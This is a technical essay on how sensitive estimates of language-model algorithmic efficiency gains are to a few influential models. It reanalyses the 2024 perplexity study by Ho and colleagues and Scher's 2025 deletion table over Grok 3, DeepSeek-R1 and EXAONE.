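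Broderick and her colleagues show that standard errors do not reveal this sensitivity. As a dataset grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, but the effect of removing the most influential 1% of observations does not, even if the regression is correctly specified and has no gross outliers. In a simple regression, the sensitivity grows with the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the explanatory variable. For the time coefficient, the divisor is the spread of the date residuals. Collinearity between date and compute makes that spread small, so regressions on both are more sensitive than most.

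A doubling time is a ratio, whereas much of this literature deals with the sign of one coefficient. A small change to the equation bridges the gap. To find out whether the doubling time is longer or shorter than T months, set R = 3.61/T, the matching rate in powers of ten per year, and fit:

score = a + b × (log10(compute) + R × year) + c × year

The new coefficient c equals g − R × b. If b is positive, c is positive when the doubling time is positive and shorter than T, and negative when progress is slower. For a threshold of six months, R is 0.60. In the seven-model example, c is 0.06 with all the models and −0.10 without S, so removing one model is enough to move the estimate across six months.

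Broderick and her colleagues calculate that trying every set of four in 400 observations would take more than 33 years at one second per fit, so they approximate the effects with a derivative. The derivative leaves out the division by 1 − leverage. For S it would predict a change in g of 0.036 when the true change is 0.1, and it could miss a model with still higher leverage entirely. Datasets of language models are small enough to avoid the approximation, at least when removing only a few models at a time. Among 200 models there are 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples, and a computer can refit a three-coefficient regression without each of them in a reasonable time.

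For larger sets, a greedy search removes the most influential model, refits the regression, and repeats. It was the only method that passed every test by Huang and colleagues. It can still miss the most influential set, because it never puts a model back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points where the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. When they reanalysed a microcredit trial from Mongolia, the greedy search made a wrong choice early on and fell steadily further behind the best possible set.

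Their own method is exact when removing models leaves the date residuals unchanged. It gives each model two values, w (date residual × residual) and c (date residual²). Under that simplification, removing a set of k models changes g by the sum of w over the removed models divided by the sum of c over the remaining ones. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest achievable change, selects the k models with the highest w + η × c, and computes the change from removing them. It uses that result as the next guess and repeats until the selection stops changing, which took a median of three rounds in their speed tests. But the date residuals do change when the rest of the equation is refitted. For S, the simplified formula gives a change of 0.07 instead of 0.10, so the analyst should always refit without the selected models before reporting anything.

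Every dataset has a most influential set, and Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) offer a formal test of whether its influence is excessive. They split the remaining data into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and use those maxima to estimate how large the maximum would be by chance. When they applied the test to a finding that rugged terrain goes with higher incomes in Africa, the influence of the Seychelles was far larger than chance would explain. The test would be difficult to apply to a time coefficient. If six models hold most of the information about g, most blocks won't contain any of them, so the maxima from those blocks will be a poor standard of comparison.

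Broderick and her colleagues advise against discarding a result just because removing a few observations would overturn it. They recommend treating it as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. A doubling time this sensitive might well have come out differently if a few developers had released other models.

### Why bootstrap intervals have long tails

Many researchers calculate the uncertainty of a doubling time with the bootstrap. They draw models from the dataset at random, with replacement, until they have a new dataset of the original size, and refit the regression. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the doubling times as the confidence interval. Each resample leaves out some models and includes others twice or more, so the bootstrap amounts to deleting many random groups of models.

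Any given model is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If only two models separate date from compute, about 13.5% of the resamples will contain neither of them, and if only three do, about 5% will contain none of them. In real data the other models scatter a little around the trend, so the software still returns an answer for those resamples, but the estimate of g can take almost any value, and the values near or below zero produce the tails. A 95% interval cuts off only 5% of the resamples, so it cannot exclude all the affected ones when they make up 13.5%.

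In the seven-model example, about a quarter of the resamples contain L but not S and give 7.2 months, and another quarter contain S but not L and give 4.1. Two fifths contain both and mostly fall in between. The remaining 9.5% contain neither, so they cannot separate date from compute and have no unique answer. An analyst whose software silently drops failed fits would get an interval from 4.1 to 7.2 months, with no sign that almost one resample in ten had failed.

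An analyst who has already run a bootstrap can find the influential models without any new fits, using a record of which models each resample contained. For each model, the analyst compares the doubling times from resamples that include it with those from resamples that don't. If the extreme values come almost entirely from resamples that lack the same two or three models, the estimate is unstable without those models. The bootstrap interval alone is not enough to identify this problem, because noisy scores across the whole dataset can also make it wide.

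Clusters of similar models can also make a bootstrap interval too narrow. If the evidence about g comes from six variants in one family, only about one resample in 400 will omit all six. Resampling whole families instead of single models omits that family from roughly 37% of resamples, and the resulting interval is closer to the real uncertainty if the six variants share the same compute estimate and training data.

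## The 2012–2023 perplexity study: what its estimate depends on

The eight-month doubling time for language models comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who released a preprint in March and a revised paper for the NeurIPS conference in December. They fit the same equation to nearly the same models in both versions, but the central estimate dropped from 8.4 months to 6.1. A few of the study's many robustness checks remove a large group of models and refit the equation, which makes them a crude version of the deletion test, though Ho and colleagues did not design them to find influential models.

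### The models and the equation

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, with perplexities on three benchmarks: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The two WikiText benchmarks consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a far larger vocabulary and training set. Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text. About 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size needed for the equation. Around 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and data from before 2017 are sparse.

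The researchers excluded models that retrieve text from an external source, compressed or pruned models, and models trained by distillation, because they expected these to scale differently. The rule is sensible, but compressed and distilled models are an obvious source of small recent models with good scores, so the sample probably contains fewer off-trend models of this kind.

The equation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

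loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more each year:

effective N = N × exp(r_N × t)

effective D = D × exp(r_D × t)

Putting these into the scaling law gives the two-term curve P + Q. (The preferred version omits E, because the data could not determine it.) The two growth rates are r_N = α_year/α_param and r_D = β_year/β_data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the rates add up:

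doubling time = 12 × 0.693 / (r_N + r_D) months

| | Preprint (95% interval) | Published version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| α_param | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| β_year | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |
| β_data | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| r_N, parameters | 0.06 | −0.01 |
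| r_D, data | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Doubling time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |

The last three rows follow from the coefficients by the formulas above, whereas the headline figures are medians over resampled datasets.

### Two yearly terms that offset each other

Nearly all the estimated progress is in the data term. In the preprint, better use of parameters would take almost 12 years to match one doubling of compute, while better use of data would take 9.2 months. In the published version, the parameter term is slightly negative. So the estimate mostly reflects newer models reaching a given perplexity with less text. Ho and colleagues point out that the equation can't distinguish better text from methods that learn more from the same text.

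But the split is very uncertain, as the preprint's intervals for the two yearly coefficients show. In the published version, the 90% interval for β_year excludes zero, although the text still calls both coefficients insignificant at the stricter 5% level.

The sum α_year + β_year is estimated more precisely than either coefficient because errors in the two tend to cancel. Across 1,000 resampled datasets, it was positive in 95.2% of the fits for the preprint and 94.9% for the published version.

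However, the doubling-time calculation divides the two coefficients by different numbers before adding them. In the published version, a unit of β_year has almost three times the effect of a unit of α_year. A fit whose plain sum is negative can therefore still imply extremely fast progress. One of the published robustness checks produced an α_year of −0.090 and a β_year of 0.070. Its growth rate is −0.090/0.168 + 0.070/0.018, or 3.35 a year, which is a doubling time of 2.5 months. Taken literally, this fit means that developers needed 1.7 times as many parameters each year and about a fiftieth of the text to reach the same performance. It is much more plausible that the data could not separate the two terms.

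### Why eight months became six

| Doubling time in months | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Preferred equation, 90% interval | – | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Across equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Across equations, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Across equations, 90% interval | – | 1.7 to 22.5 |

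The 95% interval for the preferred equation more than doubled in width, from 0.8–2.7 doublings a year to 0.8–5.0. This change is easy to miss when comparing the two main texts, because the first gives a 95% interval (4.5 to 14.3) and the second a 90% interval (3.3 to 11.3).

The published paper has two labelling mistakes. The main text labels 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, while the abstract and an appendix label it a 90% interval. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months alongside the preprint's 95% intervals. The legend of the main figure also swaps the medians, giving 6.1 months for the combined estimate and 7.5 for the preferred equation. The text, the footnote and two appendices give 7.5 months for the combined estimate and 6.1 for the preferred equation.

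The preprint and published abstracts both give a figure of about eight months, but it comes from different estimates. In the preprint, it is the preferred equation's estimate of 8.4 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. In the published abstract, it is the 7.5-month estimate across equations, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. The summary on the website of Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, still gives the preprint's interval.

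Ho and colleagues say they reviewed the data a second time and fixed the errors they found. They also changed how they combine the equations, but that affects only the combined estimate. The new results are well within the old margin of error, as they note. Still, correcting some of the records raised the preferred efficiency rate substantially, from about 2.7× a year to 3.9×. Like deleting a group of records, correcting a group shows how far the estimate moves when a limited part of the data changes.

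The difference compounds over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, with 8.4 months per doubling giving a total gain of about 7,400× and 6.1 months giving about 210,000×. Ho and colleagues quote 22,000×, which matches the 7.5-month estimate. They add that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× in the data. To observe one directly, they would have needed a much smaller recent model that matched an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, and early researchers are unlikely to have trained any such model.

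### Checks that keep most of the models

| Change to the preferred fit | Preprint (95% interval) | Published version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Compute split optimally between parameters and data | 8.6 (4.5 to 14.5) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Constant for loss that scaling cannot remove | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Term for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
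| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text and not its test text | – | 5.7 (1.7 to 12.6) |
| All models per paper, with correlated errors | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |

Within each version, these results stay fairly close to the preferred estimate. That is reassuring about the form of the equation, but it is weak evidence about influential models because most of the checks use almost the same models. Even the check on training text kept about 85% of them. It removed the 2% or so that had trained on neither the training text nor the test text, and the 13% or so that had trained on both. Training on the test text would normally be a serious problem, but removing both groups shortened the doubling time by less than half a month.

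The last row of the table concerns papers that supplied many models. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues mention 14 from the paper on OPT, Meta's family of models. They worried that errors shared within a paper would make the results look too certain, so their preferred fit uses at most three models per paper. This excluded about 50 models according to the main text, and about 35 according to an appendix.

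As an alternative they kept every model and estimated how strongly the errors within a paper are correlated. The correlation was about 0.45, which they describe as not very strong. It is strong enough to matter for a large family, however. If k errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent observations. For 14 models that is about two, and for three models it is 1.6. Since all the models in a paper share a publication date, the 14 OPT models provide little more evidence about the yearly trend than three of them would. (They can still provide a lot of evidence about size, because their errors partly cancel when an analyst compares them with each other.)

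The correlated fit also shows how unstable the split between parameters and data is. In the preprint, that fit's coefficients give r_N = 0.34 and r_D = 0.52, compared with 0.06 and 0.90 in the preferred fit. The total is only slightly lower, at 0.86 instead of 0.96, but the share from parameters is 40% instead of 6%.

### Differences in how papers measured perplexity

Every perplexity depends on details of the test, and many papers don't report them all. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%. They also list differences between papers that are as large as that or larger:

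- Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered the perplexity of one otherwise unchanged model by about 30%, which is equivalent to more than three years of progress.
- In a reimplementation of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, or nearly four years' worth.
- Undoing quirks in how WikiText-103 separates words improved perplexity by about 10%.
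- Evaluating text in larger steps, which is cheaper, can raise it by around 10%.

Ho and colleagues argue that these differences mostly add noise, because the average test procedure would have to improve implausibly fast to explain a 10% gain every year. This is a good argument if the estimated yearly trend depends on many models. If it depends on only a few, the way their papers ran the tests could shift the estimate by a lot, and averaging over 200 others would not correct it.

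A longer context, meaning more preceding text for the model to use in each prediction, also lowers perplexity. The researchers roughly estimate that the yearly gain from longer contexts is 10% to 60% as large as the gain from algorithmic progress. Some of that gain is real progress, since models needed new methods to handle long texts, and some may reflect an easier test.

### Keeping only the older architectures

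Two of the checks remove a large part of the sample. One drops the 103 transformers and keeps 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks. The preprint's 95% interval for the doubling time was −30.6 to 34.8 months, and the published version reports a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months instead.

The published interval looks narrower than the preprint's, but it casts more doubt on the estimate. Resamples with slow progress or slow decline have the largest positive and negative doubling times, so a percentile interval cuts them off and keeps those with fast progress or fast decline. At least 90% of the published resamples therefore imply either a doubling in 8.0 months or less, or a decline so fast that the compute needed doubles in 11.7 months or less. No more than about 10% are in between, where most people would expect the true rate to be if progress was slow. In the preprint, the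 corresponding gap runs only from −0.4 to 0.3 doublings a year and contains about 5% of the resamples.

The non-transformers alone provide almost no usable evidence about the rate. Removing the transformers takes away the most recent and largest models, which would almost always make date and compute harder to separate, so the result doesn't show that the transformers caused all the progress.

Ho and colleagues also kept all the models and gave transformers their own factor. They found that the architecture was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute in the preprint and 9.6 times more in the published version, or nearly two years of progress. (By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to the change from recurrent networks to transformers, whose benefit it finds depends on scale.) Once the transformer has its own term, the coefficients imply that the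 rest of the trend speeds up, from 8.7 months to 5.7 in the preprint and from 6.6 to 3.4 in the published version, although one would expect it to slow down. In both versions β_year rose and β_data fell, so their ratio grew a lot. A poorly determined β_data is a more likely explanation than a real slowdown or speed-up.

Another check let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the cut-off in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. Because the data before then are sparse, the earlier rate depends on a few models, and Ho and colleagues describe the test as underpowered.

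### Models with an unknown number of epochs

The second check that removes many models concerns how to count training data. The preferred fit counts the training text once, no matter how many epochs (complete passes through the text) a model was trained for. Some papers report between 100 and 1,000 epochs, and a model trained for 100 epochs used about 100 times as much compute as 6 × N × D gives with the text counted once. For such models, the study measures savings in parameters and distinct text, which are not quite the same as savings in FLOP.

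To test whether this matters, Ho and colleagues replaced the size of the text with the number of tokens seen, which is the size times the number of epochs. They also tried a version in which each repeated pass counts for less than the one before. Many papers do not report the number of epochs, so for each definition they either dropped those models (about 90 in the preprint and 100 in the published version) or assumed one epoch. All intervals here are 95%.

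| How the fit counts data | Preprint, months | Published version, months |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training text | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen, unknown epochs dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, one epoch assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknown epochs dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
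| Diminishing returns, one epoch assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

The preprint's two results for tokens seen use the same equation and definition of data, and differ only in whether the fit includes the models with unknown epochs. Dropping those models, roughly two fifths of the sample, cut the doubling time from 9.1 months to 3.5, which raised the efficiency rate from 2.5× a year to about 11×. This is the largest effect of removing models in the preprint.

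After the data corrections, dropping the same kind of models had the opposite effect, lengthening the doubling time in the published version from 1.7 months to 3.0. The estimate that assumes one epoch had fallen from 9.1 months before the corrections to 1.7 after them. An estimate that changes this much after an ordinary review of the data is too imprecise to be a useful measure of the rate of progress.

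Ho and colleagues changed their assessment accordingly. In the preprint they concluded that their results were robust to the choice of definition, but in the published version they call the estimates "highly noisy" and suggest that assuming one epoch may be a poor way to fill the gaps. They also doubt that tokens seen is a good measure, since models gain much less from repeated text after about four epochs. Both points are reasonable. If a model made 200 passes, assuming one would understate its tokens by a factor of 200, which could easily make an ordinary model look off-trend.

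The comparison therefore mixes the influence of the models with the effect of wrong token counts. A cleaner test would keep the original definition (the size of the training text) and drop the same 90 or 100 models. Any change in the doubling time would then come only from removing those models.

### Matching models directly

Ho and colleagues also tried a method that needs no compute coefficient. They picked a reference model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and fitted a line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that performance fell.

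| Reference model | Preprint, months | Published version, months |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, 2019) | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 5.9 | – |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 6.9 | – |
| ALiBi (a transformer with a different way of encoding word order) | – | 16.6 |

The preprint's results differ by a factor of 2.5, which Ho and colleagues attribute to the choice of reference performance. That can't fully explain the gap between Megatron-LM and GPT-2, because the two loss ranges overlap. The models on the Megatron-LM line had losses between 2.87 and 3.06, and those on the GPT-2 line had losses between 2.79 and 2.93. Much of the gap probably comes from which few models happened to fall in each range.

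GPT-2 is also an awkward reference because its training data did not include Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues name it as an example of a model whose WikiText perplexity is worse as a result. Later models trained on Wikipedia could match GPT-2's score with less compute without being more efficient in general, which would make the 5.9-month estimate too short.

In the published version, these are the later models on each line:

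- **Megatron-LM:** Compressive Transformer, ALiBi, ∞-former, Transformer + RD, B2T connection and SRU++ Large.
- **ALiBi:** ∞-former, NMST + GPT-2, Decaying Fast Weights Transformer, Transformer + GFM and B2T connection.

With so few points, the earliest and latest models have most of the leverage over the slope, and a single bad compute estimate could change it considerably. The two lines aren't independent, because ALiBi, ∞-former and B2T connection are on both. Although the lines share these models, their published loss ranges don't overlap. The range is 2.87 to 3.06 for Megatron-LM and 1.18 to 1.34 for ALiBi, but the second is probably in base-10 logarithms. Converted to natural logarithms, it becomes 2.72 to 3.09, which contains the whole Megatron-LM range. So the two lines probably describe almost the same level of performance, yet they give estimates of 11.7 and 16.6 months.

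Both published results are slower than the preferred equation's estimate and fall above the top of its 90% interval (11.3 months). Ho and colleagues compare them only with the much wider interval across equations, 1.7 to 22.5 months, which includes them. The matching exercise covers a shorter period and depends on which models of the right quality happened to be published with known compute, so it is too weak to overturn the regression's estimate. But it is the study's most direct evidence, and in the corrected data it points to an efficiency gain of 1.7× to 2× a year instead of 3.9×.

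### The equation with a single compute term

One of the rejected equations is close to the basic regression on date and compute. It replaces the separate terms for parameters and data with total compute, C:

loss = γ + exp(α_const − α_year × t − α_compute × ln C)

The estimated α_compute in the compute-only fit was only 0.004 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.012). At that value, ten times more compute lowers the exponential part of the loss by less than 1%. In the preprint's preferred equation, ten times more parameters lower the parameter term by 14%, and ten times more data lower the data term by 9%. Because the estimated effect of compute is so small in the compute-only fit, even a small yearly gain implies very fast progress, with an estimated doubling time of one to five months.

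Ho and colleagues consider the equation badly misspecified, for two reasons. One is that it does not account for the balance between parameters and data. It predicts the same performance from a model with a single parameter and 10^24 training tokens as from one with 10^12 of each. The objection matters in practice, even though nobody trains one-parameter models, because the ratio of tokens to parameters varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the models in the dataset.

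The other reason is that when parameters and data grow together, the Chinchilla law makes loss fall more slowly with N × D than a compute-only equation with the same exponent does, so the fitted exponent has to be smaller. This is correct, but the effect is too small to explain the estimate. If N and D are equal and have the same exponent, halving the exponent on compute makes the two curves identical. With the preprint's coefficients, that would give an α_compute of roughly 0.03, about seven times the fitted value.

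They also reject the compute-only equation because it predicts poorly. In the preprint's leave-one-out cross-validation, its average squared error was 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for the preferred equation. But 0.72 is suspiciously high. The preferred equation explains about 91% of the variation with an error of 0.049, so the total variance must be around 0.54. An error of 0.72 is therefore worse than predicting the average loss for every model, which the compute-only equation could do by setting both slopes to zero. The most likely explanation is that the software failed to find a good fit.

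The published version supports this. It reports an error of about 0.055, which is only slightly higher than the preferred equation's 0.047 to 0.048 and lower than that of any equation without a yearly gain. But the surrounding text still describes the predictions as far worse than all the others. It also repeats the preprint's values for α_compute and the doubling time, so those values may come from the failed fit.

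The best remaining argument against the compute-only equation is the imbalance between parameters and data. Collinearity could also have produced a result like this. To find out which problem is responsible, an analyst could refit the equation to the corrected data, check that the fit converged, and look at the doubling time after each deletion.

### The missing table of deletions

Neither version of the paper has a table of doubling times with each model removed, although the study had already done most of the computation for one. It compared about 90 specifications (15 equations, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients) by leave-one-out cross-validation. Every refit gave a new doubling time, but both versions report only the average prediction error.

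Cross-validation could hardly distinguish the best equation in the preprint, which had an error of 0.0485, from the preferred one, which had an error of 0.0486. The published estimates across equations range from 0.9 to 24.6 months at the 95% level, even though most of the equations predict about equally well.

The bootstrap results are also too coarse to replace the table. The intervals come from 100 resamples, so two or three at each end determine the limits of a 95% interval. This is probably why the published paper gives the lower limit of the preferred estimate as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another.

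Other researchers can run the test with the study's code, which Epoch AI hosts in the public repository lm-algorithmic-progress. They should use the corrected data and keep the preferred equation's penalty fixed, because choosing it again after each deletion would mix the effect of the deletion with the effect of a new penalty. They should record r_N + r_D as well as the estimate in months.

A model can also have more than one row in the dataset, for example if its developers tested it on both WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank. The analyst should remove all of a model's rows together. The next step would be to remove whole papers, because the correlation within a paper is 0.45.

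The data review raised the preferred growth rate from 1.43 to 1.97 doublings a year. If removing one model or one paper changes the rate by a similar amount, that model or paper affects the estimate as much as all the corrections between the two versions combined.

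## A leave-one-out test on models from 2023–2025: Grok 3, Llama 3.1 and EXAONE

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a later analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025, does include a table of deletions. It estimates that efficiency improves by 16× to 60× a year, compared with roughly 3× in the perplexity study. Its author, Aaron Scher, works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When a critic argued in the comments that two models were responsible for the high figure, Scher used the table to reply.

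### Lines through record-setting models

Scher estimated a separate efficiency rate for each score threshold instead of running a regression on date and compute. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that scored at least that much, in order of release. He kept the first one and every later one that used less training compute than all the models before it. Then he fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. The line's downward slope is the efficiency rate at that threshold, in powers of ten per year.

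| Threshold | Record-setters | First and last | Slope | Slope after removing one model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023, Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 0.96 to 1.35 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023, Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 0.06 to 7.01 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 0.89 to 1.52 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024, Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 1.70 to 2.50 | 9 |
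| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024, Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 1.13 to 1.41 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 1.33 to 3.98 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 0.93 to 4.22 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025, Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 3.52 to 5.32 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 0.32 | – | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 1.05 | – | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 0.75 | – | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgment. He gave less weight to the lowest thresholds, where early small models are missing from the data, and none to the highest, where the record-setting models span only a few weeks. The weighted mean slope is 1.76, or 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves every two months. The median slope is 1.21, or 16× a year, at which the compute needed halves about every three months.

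The line for the threshold of 45 has a slope of 4.48, or 30,000× a year. It has 12% of the weight but accounts for 30% of the weighted mean. Without it, the weighted mean would be 1.39, or 25× a year.

### Why the end points matter so much

Most models have no effect on these lines. Of the 80 models that reached the threshold of 5, 73 never set a record, so deleting any one of them doesn't change the line. Among the record-setters, the first and last have the most leverage. The line for the threshold of 10 is fitted to three models, released in March 2023, July 2023 and April 2024, with leverages of 0.70, 0.36 and 0.94.

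If the first and last models came out close together, a small error in either compute estimate produces a large error in the yearly rate. At the threshold of 50, the two record-setters are 36 days apart, and the later one used about 7% less compute. If one of the two estimates were off by 30%, the slope would shift by about 1.2 powers of ten a year, which would change the yearly rate by a factor of 14. At the threshold of 20, the first and last models are 28 months apart, and the same error in the ratio between their compute estimates would correspond to only 0.05 powers of ten a year.

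Ho and colleagues warn about this in their 2025 study of 38 benchmarks, which includes a similar exercise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, in a year.

The lines also share start and end dates. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the lines at those four levels start on the same date. The lines at 15, 20 and 25 all end on 15 July 2025, and those from 30 to 50 all end on 10 September 2025. The nine lines with any weight have only five start dates and four end dates, so they are far from nine independent estimates.

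Errors in the compute estimates don't average out either, because the method picks the lowest value. Suppose ten models used the same amount of compute, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will on average be about 2.9 times too low. These errors make the slope too steep, because later models get on a line by having a low estimate, while the first model only has to be first. The slope also can't be negative, whatever the data, because every record-setter used less compute than the one before.

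Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, had wrong compute estimates. He checked the models that affected the lines most and corrected some of their estimates. Extreme points can also distort economists' estimates of what the most efficient firms in an industry can produce. *Robust Frontier and Efficiency Analysis with frontiles* describes software with outlier checks to help users decide how many of these points to trim.

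### The exchange over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, argued that two models were driving the results, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 (plus Grok 4 in the versions that included it). Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models with ordinary methods would match them with far less compute, which would make the lines steep. Shah expected that removing these models would bring the results close to earlier estimates. He suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

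He also objected to the spread of the results. Across versions of the analysis, estimates for single thresholds ranged from 1.15× to about 30,000× a year, and some were far higher with Grok 4.

Scher replied with the deletion table. Llama 3.1-405B is a record-setter only at the threshold of 25, and it isn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 does affect the slope at 45, but without it the slope is still about 3.5, or more than 3,000× a year. He also pointed to the lines at 30, 35 and 40, which contain neither model and have slopes of 1.22, 1.41 and 1.22. When he reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64 (44× a year) and the median stayed at 1.21.

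Shah withdrew the claim, saying he hadn't looked at the deletion results carefully enough. When he looked again at the graph for Llama's threshold, he noticed that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model from LG AI Research, was also a key point on that line. "No idea what's going on with that model," he wrote. He still thought a drop from 1.76 to 1.64 was large for two models to cause, and suspected that only Grok 3 was responsible.

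The table supports his claim. Removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at 45 by 0.96. That line has 8 of the 68 units of weight, so the weighted mean falls by 0.11, which is nearly all of the change.

EXAONE could matter about as much. The technical report *EXAONE 4.0* lists 12 trillion training tokens and 8.65 × 10^22 FLOP for the 1.2-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1-405B, at the other end of the line, used about 440 times as much compute. Distillation is one possible explanation for the gap. EXAONE is the last record-setter at 15, 20 and 25. If it causes the largest drop in the deletion table at all three, leaving it out would lower the weighted mean by another 0.11. The result without Grok 3 and EXAONE would then be about 1.54, or 35× a year.

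### The largest entries in the deletion table

When Scher removes a record-setter, he has to recompute the list of records, because a model that had been beaten may now qualify. One deletion can therefore change a line completely. The deletion formula for ordinary regressions doesn't account for such changes, so each deletion needs a new fit.

| Model removed | Threshold | Slope before | Slope after | Change in weighted mean |
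|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (probably) | 10 | 1.85 | 7.01 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (probably) | 40 | 1.22 | 4.22 | +0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (probably) | 35 | 1.41 | 3.98 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 1.85 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Grok 3 | 45 | 4.48 | 3.52 | −0.11 |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B (probably) | 25 | 2.32 | 1.70 | −0.08 |

The last column is derived from Scher's weights and includes only the change at that one threshold. The models marked "probably" are inferred from the release dates and slopes.

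The three largest changes all make progress look faster. At the threshold of 10, GPT-4 came first, and a model released four months later (probably the smallest Llama 2) used about 250 times less compute. The April 2024 model used only about 10% less than that. The slope of the line therefore depends on whether a deletion leaves in the large drop or the nearly flat part after it. The large drop isn't a fair measure of progress, since GPT-4 scored far above 10.

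The changes at thresholds 35 and 40 matter more for the argument between Scher and Shah. The first record-setter on both lines came out on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Grok 3 followed four weeks later with far more compute, so it set no record at either threshold. Without R1 in the data, Grok 3 would almost certainly be the first model on both lines, which is probably why the slopes jump to around 4. Together the two changes would raise the weighted mean from 1.76 to about 2.41, or from 57× a year to about 260×.

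Shah was therefore wrong about this dataset, but the concern about the method is valid. Deleting Grok 3 changes the result only modestly because R1 takes its place as the starting point at two other thresholds. If DeepSeek had released R1 a month later, Grok 3 would have been the starting point at three thresholds, and the headline result could have been several times higher with the same methods.

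Scher concluded from the table that outliers were not a main cause of the fast rates, mainly because slopes usually stayed high after a deletion. That is a fair reading of the lower ends of the ranges, except at 10. He also describes the ranges as moderate, but at 10, 35 and 40 they span 6.9, 2.6 and 3.3 powers of ten.

Scher also compared two models outside the main analysis. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and seven and a half months later released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which performed better with only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is an elevenfold reduction in training compute, or about 46× a year. The comparison is useful because it doesn't involve Grok or Llama. However, Scher says he picked the pair partly because he expected their training compute to be very different, so it illustrates fast progress more than it tests for it.

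### Uncertain and missing compute estimates

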